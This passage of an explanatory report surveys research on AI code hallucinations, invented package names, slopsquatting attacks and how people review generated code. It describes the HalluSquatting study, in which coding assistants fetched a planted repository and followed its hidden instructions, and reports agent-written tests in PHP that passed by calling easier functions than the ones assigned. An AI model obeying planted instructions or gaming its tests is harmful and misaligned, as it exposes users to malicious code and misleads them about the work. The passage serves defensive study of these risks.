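All 17 models did poorly on the middle version, 1.3. Of the programs GPT-5.4 wrote for version 1.3 using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, 25.3% passed under that version, but 69.3% passed under version 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz conclude that the model tends to write for the newer version regardless of which one the prompt asks for.

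The scoring probably exaggerates the problem, because programs that ran but triggered a warning about an outdated feature counted as failures. Such warnings were common among the stronger models' failures. But many tests only checked that the program returned the right kind of object, so some programs that passed may have been wrong.

The researchers also asked the models to repair programs that had stopped working in a newer version, and gave them notes on what had changed. Depending on the model, 19% to 59% of the repairs succeeded. Several models repaired every program for version 2.0 and almost none for 1.3.

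Web search does not always help either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed a task even though it could search the web for the right call. The task needed a mathematical function that PyTorch added after the version in use, so the correct solution was to use SciPy's instead. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an older test in which GPT-4o solved 39.9% of 116 version-specific Python problems, even with ten attempts at each.

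### Requests that nobody can satisfy

Ordinary tests require a model to find a name that exists, but Dasu and colleagues put an invented name in the request itself. They wrote 270 requests that nobody could satisfy, each with a note explaining why. One was for the Rust package `serde_ultra`, which nobody has published, and another was for an exact count of the different items in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory, which is mathematically impossible. They also wrote 91 solvable controls by slightly changing such requests, for instance by substituting a real package.

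They gave all 361 to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and collected 6,137 answers. On the impossible requests, 54% of the answers were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were other sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

The models hallucinated on about 5% of the 1,547 solvable requests and wrongly refused only one. They therefore had plenty of room to refuse more, and were not balancing helpfulness against caution.

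Larger models did better, but not equally on everything. These are hallucination rates in percent:

| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Invented packages and features | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 32 | 61 | 85 |

A likely reason is that textbooks and forums repeatedly explain the famous impossibility results, while nobody writes that `serde_ultra` was never published. A model can learn the impossibility results from more training, but finding out that a package doesn't exist requires checking the registry. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 invented npm and Rust packages.

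MiniMax-M3 was the exception, with a rate of 31% on invented packages and features. It also reasoned at great length. On 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without answering. With a limit eight times as high, it still left five of the 28 unanswered.

The models' responses depended mostly on how a name looked. They caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but accepted a well-spelled fictional npm package 94% of the time. When asked about the fictional package `dotenv-vault-lite`, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip. 66% of the hallucinations came without any warning. In another 19%, the code followed a warning that the request might be impossible or the package might not exist.

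Wording also seemed to matter. Requests for an example to use in internal documentation produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. But each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests themselves may explain some of the gap.

The planted names limit how well the benchmark's results apply to everyday use. A user who names a package implies that it exists, so the 54% measures how often models accept a false premise, not how often they invent things unprompted. Users do make such requests when they misremember a name or copy one from another assistant's answer. But the 5% rate on the solvable controls is probably closer to what a well-informed user would see.

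Dasu and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, so the results may not apply to them. The table also does not isolate the effect of model size, because the 12 smaller models ran in a compressed form and the five larger ones did not.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers and was given the note explaining why each request was impossible. Its verdicts matched one researcher's labels on 94% of 138 sampled answers. The researcher first labelled the answers without seeing the verdicts but then reviewed every disagreement, which could have raised the match rate. Claude and the researcher agreed only 67% of the time on how a model had hallucinated, so the 66% without a warning is a rough estimate.

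### Whether more of the project helps

A company's own functions do not appear in public training data, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* lists private code as an open challenge. Zhang and colleagues tried showing models more of the project by adding to the prompt the ten passages that shared the most words with the request. ChatGPT's success rate rose from 10.40% to 14.78%, and the other five models gained between 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points.

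In one task, ChatGPT without the added passages called `self.items.popitem()` on an object that has no `items`. With the passages, it used the project's own `self.pop` and solved the task. But it also failed about 30% of the tasks it had solved without them. As with the wrong documentation in CloudAPIBench, irrelevant code could make the model fail a task it would otherwise have solved.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, ran a larger experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models wrote tests for functions in real projects in five languages. The prompt contained either little more than the function itself or the whole file around it. The table shows the percentage of generated tests that failed because of an API hallucination and the percentage that passed:

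| Language | API hallucination, function only | API hallucination, whole file | Passed, function only | Passed, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 48.05 | 36.09 | 6.98 | 10.74 |
| Go | 18.89 | 14.35 | 22.51 | 31.59 |
| Ruby | 42.17 | 41.88 | 8.69 | 14.01 |
| Julia | 47.90 | 50.10 | 13.59 | 16.91 |
| PHP | 35.55 | 40.61 | 12.39 | 19.56 |

More tests passed in every language, but hallucinations became clearly rarer only in Rust and Go. For PHP, Le and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt gives the model more opportunities to misuse a framework's functions. Their counting method may also have contributed, because they recorded only one cause for each failed test. Failures to compile fell by 7 points in Julia and 5 in PHP, so some tests that previously would not have compiled may now have failed on an invented call instead.

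In Rust and Go, the share of tests with faulty logic rose by about 4 percentage points as hallucinations fell. Some of the tests that no longer failed on a missing function apparently ran and checked for the wrong result.

Letting the model explore the project and run its code made a much bigger difference. On a smaller sample, Le and colleagues compared single answers with those of Claude Code, an agent that could open any file and run and correct its tests. The share of passing tests rose from 42.6% to 98.4% in Go, from 38.5% to 72.3% in Rust and from 48.3% to 59.8% in PHP.

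In PHP, however, the share of tests that called the function they were supposed to test fell from 98.9% to 27.6%. Many of the passing tests called easier functions instead.

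## From 2024: packages that do not exist and the attackers who register them

Installing an invented package fails only until somebody publishes a package under that name, whereas calling an invented function fails every time. Once the package exists, the install command succeeds and the programmer no longer sees the error that would have exposed the mistake.

Installation can also run code before the user's program starts. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Have a Package for You!* that an attacker who publishes a Python or JavaScript package can run any code on the machine that installs it. According to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026), an npm package could include a script that ran automatically during installation, as could any of its dependencies. Such a script typically has the same access as the user, which may include saved passwords and keys. A call to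 `open_append` cannot do this because the function does not exist.

npm has since narrowed this route. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the installer would no longer run scripts from dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them. Version 12 came out on 8 July 2026, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. The change helps someone who installs a malicious package and notices before using it. It does not help someone whose program goes on to import the package, because importing a package runs its code too.

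### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that a model has invented, so that people who trust the model's suggestion install the attacker's code. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to a conversation in April 2025 between its author and Seth Larson. Typosquatting, an older attack, relies on users mistyping the name of a real package, whereas slopsquatting works when users type the name exactly as the model gave it.

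The attacker does not have to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.

In an early test, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the name `huggingface-cli`, which models had repeatedly recommended although no such package existed. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. The count does not show how many of those downloads followed a model's suggestion.

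### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They prompted 16 models with questions from Stack Overflow and with tasks that a language model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers collected the names in any install commands. They also asked the model twice for a list of packages, once for its code and once for the original prompt. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

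The models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of their packages on average, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. These percentages are shares of recommended packages, not of code samples. They are slightly too low if anyone had already registered some of the invented names, because those counted as real.

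An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if models repeat it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated the same name all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never repeated it for 39%. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens did not lower the rate of invented names. Many of these names are therefore the model's most probable answer rather than the result of an unlucky random choice.

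Most of the distinct invented names (81%) each came from only one model. Few were near-misspellings of real names. Of the 76,489 distinct names invented for Python, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, while 48.6% differed from every real name by at least six. Real JavaScript packages made up 8.7% of the names. Packages that had once existed but had since disappeared accounted for only 133.

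All 16 models invented more packages when the question or the package had become popular within the past year. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts, since a model's training data contains little or nothing about a recent package.

### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The November 2026 version of the study checks the names against the live registries and replaces all earlier figures:

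| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

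These rates are close to those of OpenAI's models in 2024, and DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out. The comparison is inexact because Churilov took package names from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates. But the models worked without tools, and an agent that can look up a package should do better.

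Small models still hallucinate far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers cannot register all 104 names, though. Four, for example, begin with a prefix that npm reserves for one organisation.

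Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. The models were probably trained on many of the same tutorials, some of which use informal names for packages. They may also extend naming conventions too far, such as by treating part of a package as a separate package.

### Import names and package names

Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported 127 shared names, partly because they had mistaken correct code for hallucinations. In Python, the name in an import line can differ from the name that the installer needs. For instance, a program that uses the image library OpenCV needs both of these lines, the first in a terminal and the second in the program:

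```
pip install opencv-python
import cv2
```

The package `opencv-python` contains the module `cv2`. A checker that takes `cv2` from the import line and looks for a package with that name reports a made-up package, even though the code is correct. Spracklen and colleagues had avoided import lines for this reason.

The new version drops a name that appears only in import lines if it belongs to a known package. If a model also told the user to install the name, it stays on the list, because the installer would fetch whatever somebody had registered under it. Churilov also found that the figure of 127 was itself a miscount, since the stored data gave 139 names:

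| Step | Names |
|---|---|
| Shared names in the stored data | 139 |
| Correct import names of real packages | −26 |
| Packages that existed before the model named them | −5 |
| Error in extracting the name | −1 |
| Status unclear | −3 |
| Remaining | 104 |

The corrections also lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth, from 4.62% to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some mistakes of this kind probably remain, because the table that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 of the common ones.

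Modules that come with Python cause a similar problem, since nobody has to install them. Counting them as packages would have raised the hallucination rate in the study of eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. That increase of 7.6 percentage points is larger than the hallucination rate Churilov found for any of the five newer models.

### Whether anyone registers the names

In April 2026 Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket. A day later, the list went into a public repository by mistake and stayed there until November. This made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

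Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) were registered. The rate was practically the same for names on the public list (1 of 104) as for the others (24 of 2,178). Among names of similar length and frequency, Churilov found that none of 87 public names and two of 101 unpublished ones had been registered. Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but with so few names the test could reliably detect only a large one, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

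One of the 25 registered packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, including one that its publisher said was meant to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which may not all be attacks, because researchers and defenders also register names.

A further risk is that the models kept recommending at least 23 packages that had contained malware, even after the registries removed them.

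### Packages for Rust

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) examined Rust, which has different rules for packages, called crates. Naming a crate in a program does not download it. The programmer first has to list it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`. Rust's build tool can then run code from the crate while building the program, so a malicious crate can again do harm before the program starts.

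The researchers gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. The answers contained 48,494 references to crates, and 22.23% of these matched no known crate. The rate ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus.

Nearly half of the supposedly invented names (45.47%) were real modules that the researchers' program had mistaken for separate crates. One was `thread`, which belongs to Rust's standard library. If a model writes `thread::spawn` without first importing `thread`, the program does not compile, but nobody needs to install a crate. About 86% of the remaining cases were within five characters of a real crate's name, and a third lacked a hyphen that the real name has.

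The overall rate is probably too high. Five of the ten most frequent invented names, such as `tu32` and `thashset`, look like ordinary parts of Rust (`u32` and `HashSet`) with a stray "t" that could come from a misread tab character. Such parsing errors might also help explain why model size made so little difference. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was 20.41% with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.07% with 32 billion.

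### A package that exists but is the wrong one

A name can pass a check against the registry and still be wrong. The Python package `tabula-py` reads tables from PDF files, and a program uses it like this:

```
import tabula
tables = tabula.read_pdf('report.pdf')
```

This code is correct, but someone who sees the first line and runs `pip install tabula` gets a different package, which also exists on PyPI. The installer reports success, and the program fails only when it calls `read_pdf`. If an attacker controlled the other package, its code could already have run by then.

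*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) lists `tabula` among the names that its detector flagged in the output of two open Llama models, which people can run on their own computers. The detector first checks whether a package exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier estimates whether it is suspicious, mostly from the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. The detector flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%), and half of the flagged names existed on PyPI.

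Raj and Sahu describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they did not show that any were malicious. The classifier gave `tabula` only a 57% probability of being fake. It also flagged `haystack`, the former name of a project now published as `haystack-ai`.

Some of the flagged code may have been correct. The detector takes names from import lines as well as install commands, and it translates an import name into a package name only if PyPI has no package by that name. A correct `import tabula` can therefore be flagged. More than half of the 90 flags for existing packages concerned import names of well-known libraries, such as `pil` for the image library Pillow and `skimage` for `scikit-image`. Users are still at risk, because they can't tell from an import line which package to install.

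The 21.7% is a poor guide to the everyday rate because 105 of the 300 prompts were meant to provoke inventions, some by naming a fictional package, and the second, larger model answered only prompts on which the first had failed. The first model ran out of attempts without a clean answer at most 10% of the time on several groups of routine tasks, such as data engineering, compared with 73% on the hardest group of provocative prompts.

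### A name that spread through 237 repositories

The best-documented invented package in circulation is `react-codeshift`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding it in skills, which are text files with instructions for AI agents on how to do a certain job. These skills included instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`, a command that downloads a package from npm and runs it.

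No such package existed. The name seems to combine two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, traced it to a single change to a GitHub project in October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model. Other people copied the files, including one person who put them in more than 30 repositories and another who translated them into Japanese. By January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories, and Eriksen registered it with a harmless placeholder.

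The placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five days. Unused names normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, although downloads by people who copied the command would look the same.

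The evidence that a model invented this name is strong, because a model wrote the files in which it first appeared. Nobody used the name in an attack. A missing package is not always a sign of a model's involvement, however. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following instructions in the documentation for MikroORM, a database tool, to run a package that nobody had published.

### The npm campaign of August 2026

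Between 4 and 6 August 2026, somebody published more than 700 malicious packages on npm. OpenSourceMalware, which later counted 788, published a first-hand analysis, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. The package it examined most closely was disguised as a component for mobile payments. Importing it downloaded malware for Windows, macOS or Linux that could steal information and let the attacker control the computer.

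None of this needed an install script, so npm's change the previous month did not protect programs that imported the package. In *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, Loupia (2026) links the attacker's choice of method to that change.

This campaign did real harm, but its link to AI-invented names is only suspected. OpenSourceMalware calls it slopsquatting in the headline but writes in the text that the names "appear to" be either AI inventions or randomly generated variants of real names. The analysis includes no test of whether any model recommends them. Loupia's headline omits this doubt and presents the campaign as exploiting AI hallucinations.

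### HalluSquatting

In July 2026, Spira, Cohen and colleagues published research under the name HalluSquatting that showed a complete attack, though only against their own test machines. Their paper, *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, covers GitHub repositories and agent skills instead of packages. Users often ask an assistant to "clone", or copy, a repository without naming its owner. The full address includes the owner's name, so the assistant has to look it up or guess.

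Without tools, six models gave wrong answers to 92.4% of requests about ten repositories from 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous repositories from 2018 or earlier. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the model gave an owner's name that nobody had registered, so an attacker could claim it.

For one popular repository, the researchers registered such a name and used it to host a repository with hidden instructions for AI agents. They then asked six coding assistants for the real repository, with 20 trials for each setup. The assistants fetched the false repository and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the setup. Windsurf fetched it in all 20 trials and carried out the instructions in 13. In a similar test with invented skills, three general assistants did so in 40% to 100% of trials.

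In these trials, the invented name led the assistant to the researchers' repository. Spira and colleagues report no real victims.

The assistants did much better when they searched the web first. In 1,381 runs of the coding assistant Cursor CLI that produced an address, 93.4% of the addresses were right after a search and 0.9% without one. Whether the assistants searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone" the test repository, and it was wrong every time. When asked to print the command for cloning it, the same model searched in 80% of runs and was wrong in 20%. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern and was wrong in 6% of runs with the first wording and 90% with the second.

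## From 2021: users are told to check the code

GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic tell users of their coding assistants to review and test the generated code, and their terms leave users responsible for what they do with it. This is reasonable, since the user knows best what the code is for, but checking code takes knowledge and time. Even a user who asks for append mode and gets `open('f.txt', 'w')` has to know what `'w'` does and read the line closely enough to notice it.

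*scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for finding mistakes in scientific programs, cites a survey of 868 scientists who write code. Most said their training was inadequate for the software development their work required, and they made limited use of testing and code review.

### The first controlled experiment

In 2021 Xu and colleagues measured how a code generator affects programmers' work. They built a plugin for PyCharm, a program for writing Python. The user typed a request and got up to seven generated snippets, followed by up to seven found on Stack Overflow. The 31 participants included 12 software engineers and 11 computer science students, and all had some experience with Python. Each participant worked on up to eight tasks, half of them with the plugin, from a set of 14 that ranged from sorting numbers to drawing charts.

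The plugin made no significant difference to speed or correctness. Tasks done with it took an estimated 16 seconds longer and scored 0.44 points higher out of 10. The time estimate was so uncertain that the data would also fit a real difference of about six minutes in either direction.

Participants liked the plugin better than these results might suggest. Fifteen rated the experience as at least somewhat positive, 15 as neutral and one as somewhat negative. They most often praised the plugin for helping them find code they knew but could not fully remember. One participant remembered "the shape" of the code and could easily pick the right line. Others complained that the plugin assumed a good understanding of the library and did not explain what a snippet did.

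The researchers also compared 303 of the chosen snippets before and after editing. People changed generated snippets by 5.2 tokens on average, with a median of one token. The average for snippets from Stack Overflow was 13.2, partly because those often came with example data and printed results that the user had to delete. The median of one token could mean that the generated code was nearly right, or that people didn't look for further mistakes. The count also doesn't distinguish renaming a variable from correcting `'w'` to `'a'`, since each can be a one-token change.

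Many requests were too vague for anyone else to check the result. A programmer on the research team tried to write code for 50 requests and succeeded for 20 using only the request. That number rose to 34 when the programmer could also see the participant's file. One request, "pandas to csv", was still unclear because that participant's file did not yet contain a table to export.

### Confidence and measured results

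Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) were among the first to study programmers using GitHub Copilot. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early research on such tools, which found that programmers used them to work faster and explore alternatives, but still had to understand, check and adapt the code.

In an experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also describe, 47 participants did programming tasks in which security mattered, some of them with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Insecure code usually runs normally, as the "Hello Ada" page did, so seeing it run would not have corrected their confidence.

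Programmers can misjudge their own speed too. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers using the coding tool Cursor believed that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. They accepted less than 44% of what the tool generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code, so they were not careless. Checking and cleaning probably account for part of the slowdown. The agent was limited by current standards, so the speed figure is out of date.

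### Looking for planted mistakes

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, most of them students, three Java programs that Copilot had partly written. The researchers deliberately chose requests that led Copilot to make mistakes. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers and the wrong conservation status, although the participants' instructions included the correct status.

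Participants had 20 minutes for each program. They could run it and ask Copilot for help, but not search the web. Half of them knew Copilot had written the code, and they fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average. The other half fixed 44.6%, and 11 of those 14 people had not realised the code came from a model. Even when told to look for mistakes, people left roughly half of them in place. The unfixed bugs include both those that participants missed and those they noticed but could not repair in time.

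Eye tracking showed that participants often switched between the code and the comments that had served as Copilot's prompts, apparently to check one against the other. They also ran the programs far more often than they used a debugger, a tool that goes through a program step by step. Participants who knew about Copilot got better results, but they also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload.

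Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, ran a larger test of the effect of knowing the source. They asked 385 people to review a change to a program and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. The code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

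Both results could be right. Tang and colleagues gave people time to find and repair bugs, whereas Singh and colleagues asked for a single decision on a revision that was ready to accept. But the difference between Tang and colleagues' two groups, of 14 people each, was only just significant (p = 0.04) and may not be replicated, so labelling code as AI-written is at best a weak safeguard.

### Silent and visible failures

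The clearest comparison of silent and visible mistakes is *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues. Thirty-six people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made automatic checks fail, or defective code that passed those checks. Participants readily found the visible mistakes. They often missed the silent ones, and when they did, they were often highly confident.

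Some participants made only general checks that had little to do with the task. Others never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. In the running example, one user might check only that `open('f.txt', 'w')` runs. Another might test it in an empty folder, where it behaves like the correct line. A third could test it on an old file, see the new text and miss that the old text is gone.

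Professional data analysts seem to work in a way that makes silent mistakes easy to miss. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which 22 analysts checked analyses written by an AI. They first looked at what the AI had done, then considered whether the results made sense once something looked off. The line `df.drop(df.columns[[0]])` appears to remove the first column, so an analyst who only followed the steps could easily approve it.

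### Beginners

Someone who can't work out what a piece of code does is unlikely to find a silent mistake in it. To measure this ability, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, recruited 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course. Each student got five descriptions of short functions. For each description, they first predicted what the function should return for three inputs. They then saw code written by the model Code Llama and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. Half of the code was wrong, and the researchers had warned the students that it might be.

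One description asked for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. This is one of the wrong versions, without its comments:

```
def reverseWords(words):
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    words.sort()
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    return words
```

The expression `word[::-1]` reverses a word. For the list `['abz', 'cda']`, the correct answer is `['adc', 'zba']`, and a reader who trusts the description will expect it. The code produces that list after sorting, but then reverses every word again and returns `['cda', 'abz']`.

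Students got all three outputs right in 59% of cases when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. Even students who had understood the description failed to predict the code's outputs 58% of the time, compared with 82% for those who had misunderstood it. Students did significantly worse when the code was wrong.

Of the 32 students, 29 predicted the intended output for code that returned something else at least once. Only three said they had assumed the code would work as described. Most of the others presumably made the same assumption without noticing. Half of the students also reported cases where they could tell the code was wrong but could not predict what it would return.

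The students could not run the code, which made this test harder than everyday use. It was easier in other ways, because the functions were short and the task specified exactly which inputs to consider, while a beginner at home would have to choose them.

Beginners do better at repairing code once something else has found the mistake. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course. Students described a program to GPT-4o-mini, and the system ran the model's code against hidden tests. If the code passed, the system usually replaced it with a version with a small bug, such as a loop in a sorting program that started from the wrong position. The students were warned that the model was likely to make mistakes, and they could see which test failed.

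Students tended to rewrite the prompt when the model had made the mistake itself, often because the prompt was unclear or incomplete. When the system had planted a small bug in correct code, they more often edited the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. Many beginners can evidently fix a small bug, but these students already knew from a failing test that the code needed fixing, and an ordinary chat assistant may not provide such a test.

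These experiments don't allow a direct comparison of beginners and experts, because the two groups worked on different tasks. Most of the evidence on experts is also self-reported. Experienced developers rarely accept an agent's first attempt, according to research cited in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They guide the agent and edit its output because they consider code from a single attempt unreliable. But they still worry about missing errors. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Their most common worry, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review.

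### Why people miss mistakes

One explanation is that people trust code that reads well. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style of Copilot's code, and some found it more readable than code written by people. Saarland University (2025) describes a study in which programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely to accept suggestions uncritically than those paired with another person. Those using the assistant assumed that the code would work as intended.

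Good style cannot explain everything, though. Many students in Zi and colleagues' experiment found the code strange and hard to follow, yet still predicted that it would do what the description said. Comments made no measurable difference either. Reviewers in Singh and colleagues' experiment made more mistakes with complex code, which is presumably less pleasant to read. The most direct test would keep a bug the same and change only the style of the code around it, but none of these experiments did that.

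A second explanation is that reading code is harder than recognising its general shape. The participant who remembered "the shape" could choose well because the code was already familiar. Xu and colleagues checked the 84 snippets suggested for six requests and found only one case where the participant could arguably have made a better choice. Recognition works less well when the right and wrong lines look alike, as they do with the three modes of `open`, or with `range(1, 10)` and `range(1, 11)`.

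Singh and colleagues' result on complexity supports this explanation, as does the students' difficulty with code whose purpose they understood. However, Zi and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity. They counted a function as complex if it contained a loop or something similar, and with 160 answers they could have missed a moderate effect.

Lack of knowledge is the most obvious explanation, and there is good evidence for it among beginners. Of the 32 students in Zi and colleagues' study, 18 said the code used Python features they did not know, and 13 mentioned library functions they did not understand. Someone who has never seen `join` cannot tell whether the model used it correctly. They can only compare the code with their request and the model's explanation.

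But people also miss mistakes that take no special knowledge to spot. Everybody knows that lions don't have feathers, and the correct conservation status was in the instructions. To catch either mistake, the reader had to do the slow work of comparing each detail with the instructions, and knowing the library would not have helped.

People also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after the system had been right many times. One watched YouTube while the agent worked. Some knew they were checking less, and one called it a problem of discipline. Others realised only afterwards, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

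Reading every line is a waste of time if an agent is right 99 times out of 100 and a mistake would take a minute to fix. But the user has to estimate both numbers, and unnoticed mistakes make the first estimate too high. Someone who has accepted ten wrong file modes without noticing counts them as successes and will trust the eleventh.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: accepting wrong suggestions and overlooking what the system left out. The second may be harder to avoid in code, because a missing check or test leaves no line to question.

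Asking the assistant to explain its code is not a reliable way to avoid accepting wrong code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments with other AI advice in which explanations could make people rely on the AI more, whether or not it was right. Having people work on the problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance but took more effort. A programmer who first looked up how to append to a file could easily spot a wrong `'w'` in the assistant's code, but would then have little need for the assistant.

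### Review in late 2026

Professional programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague can inspect before it becomes part of the shared code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. Nearly two-thirds (64.9%) said that they trusted the AI's less at first, and 61.1% said that they required more evidence before approving them. The table shows some of the differences, in percent of respondents:

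| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval while doubts remain | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| Would pause the review if nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6 | 29.3 |

These are people's own accounts of what they do, and the experiments give reason to doubt that people who feel careful always are. Rahman and colleagues also cite research on public projects in which many pull requests from agents received no human review. The two findings are compatible, since a reviewer can be strict with the changes they read and still leave others unread.

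Users have more and more code to read. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, reports that in 41% of cases the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. Agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. If the request leaves something open, such as whether to keep the old results in a file, the user usually has to read the code to find out what the agent chose.

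In November 2026 the website VentureBeat reported on a survey by LeadDev, a publication for software engineers. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, gives these figures from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it joins the shared code | 82% |
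| Very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% |
| Mostly check that it runs and passes its tests | 11% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system | 18% |
| The organisation relies on agents to review the code those agents wrote | 47% |
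| The organisation tracks defects that reach live systems | 22% |

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It benefits if engineers believe that human reviewers can't keep up, and the questions may reflect that. But this interest is no particular reason to doubt the 82% figure, which suggests that people still do most of the reviewing.

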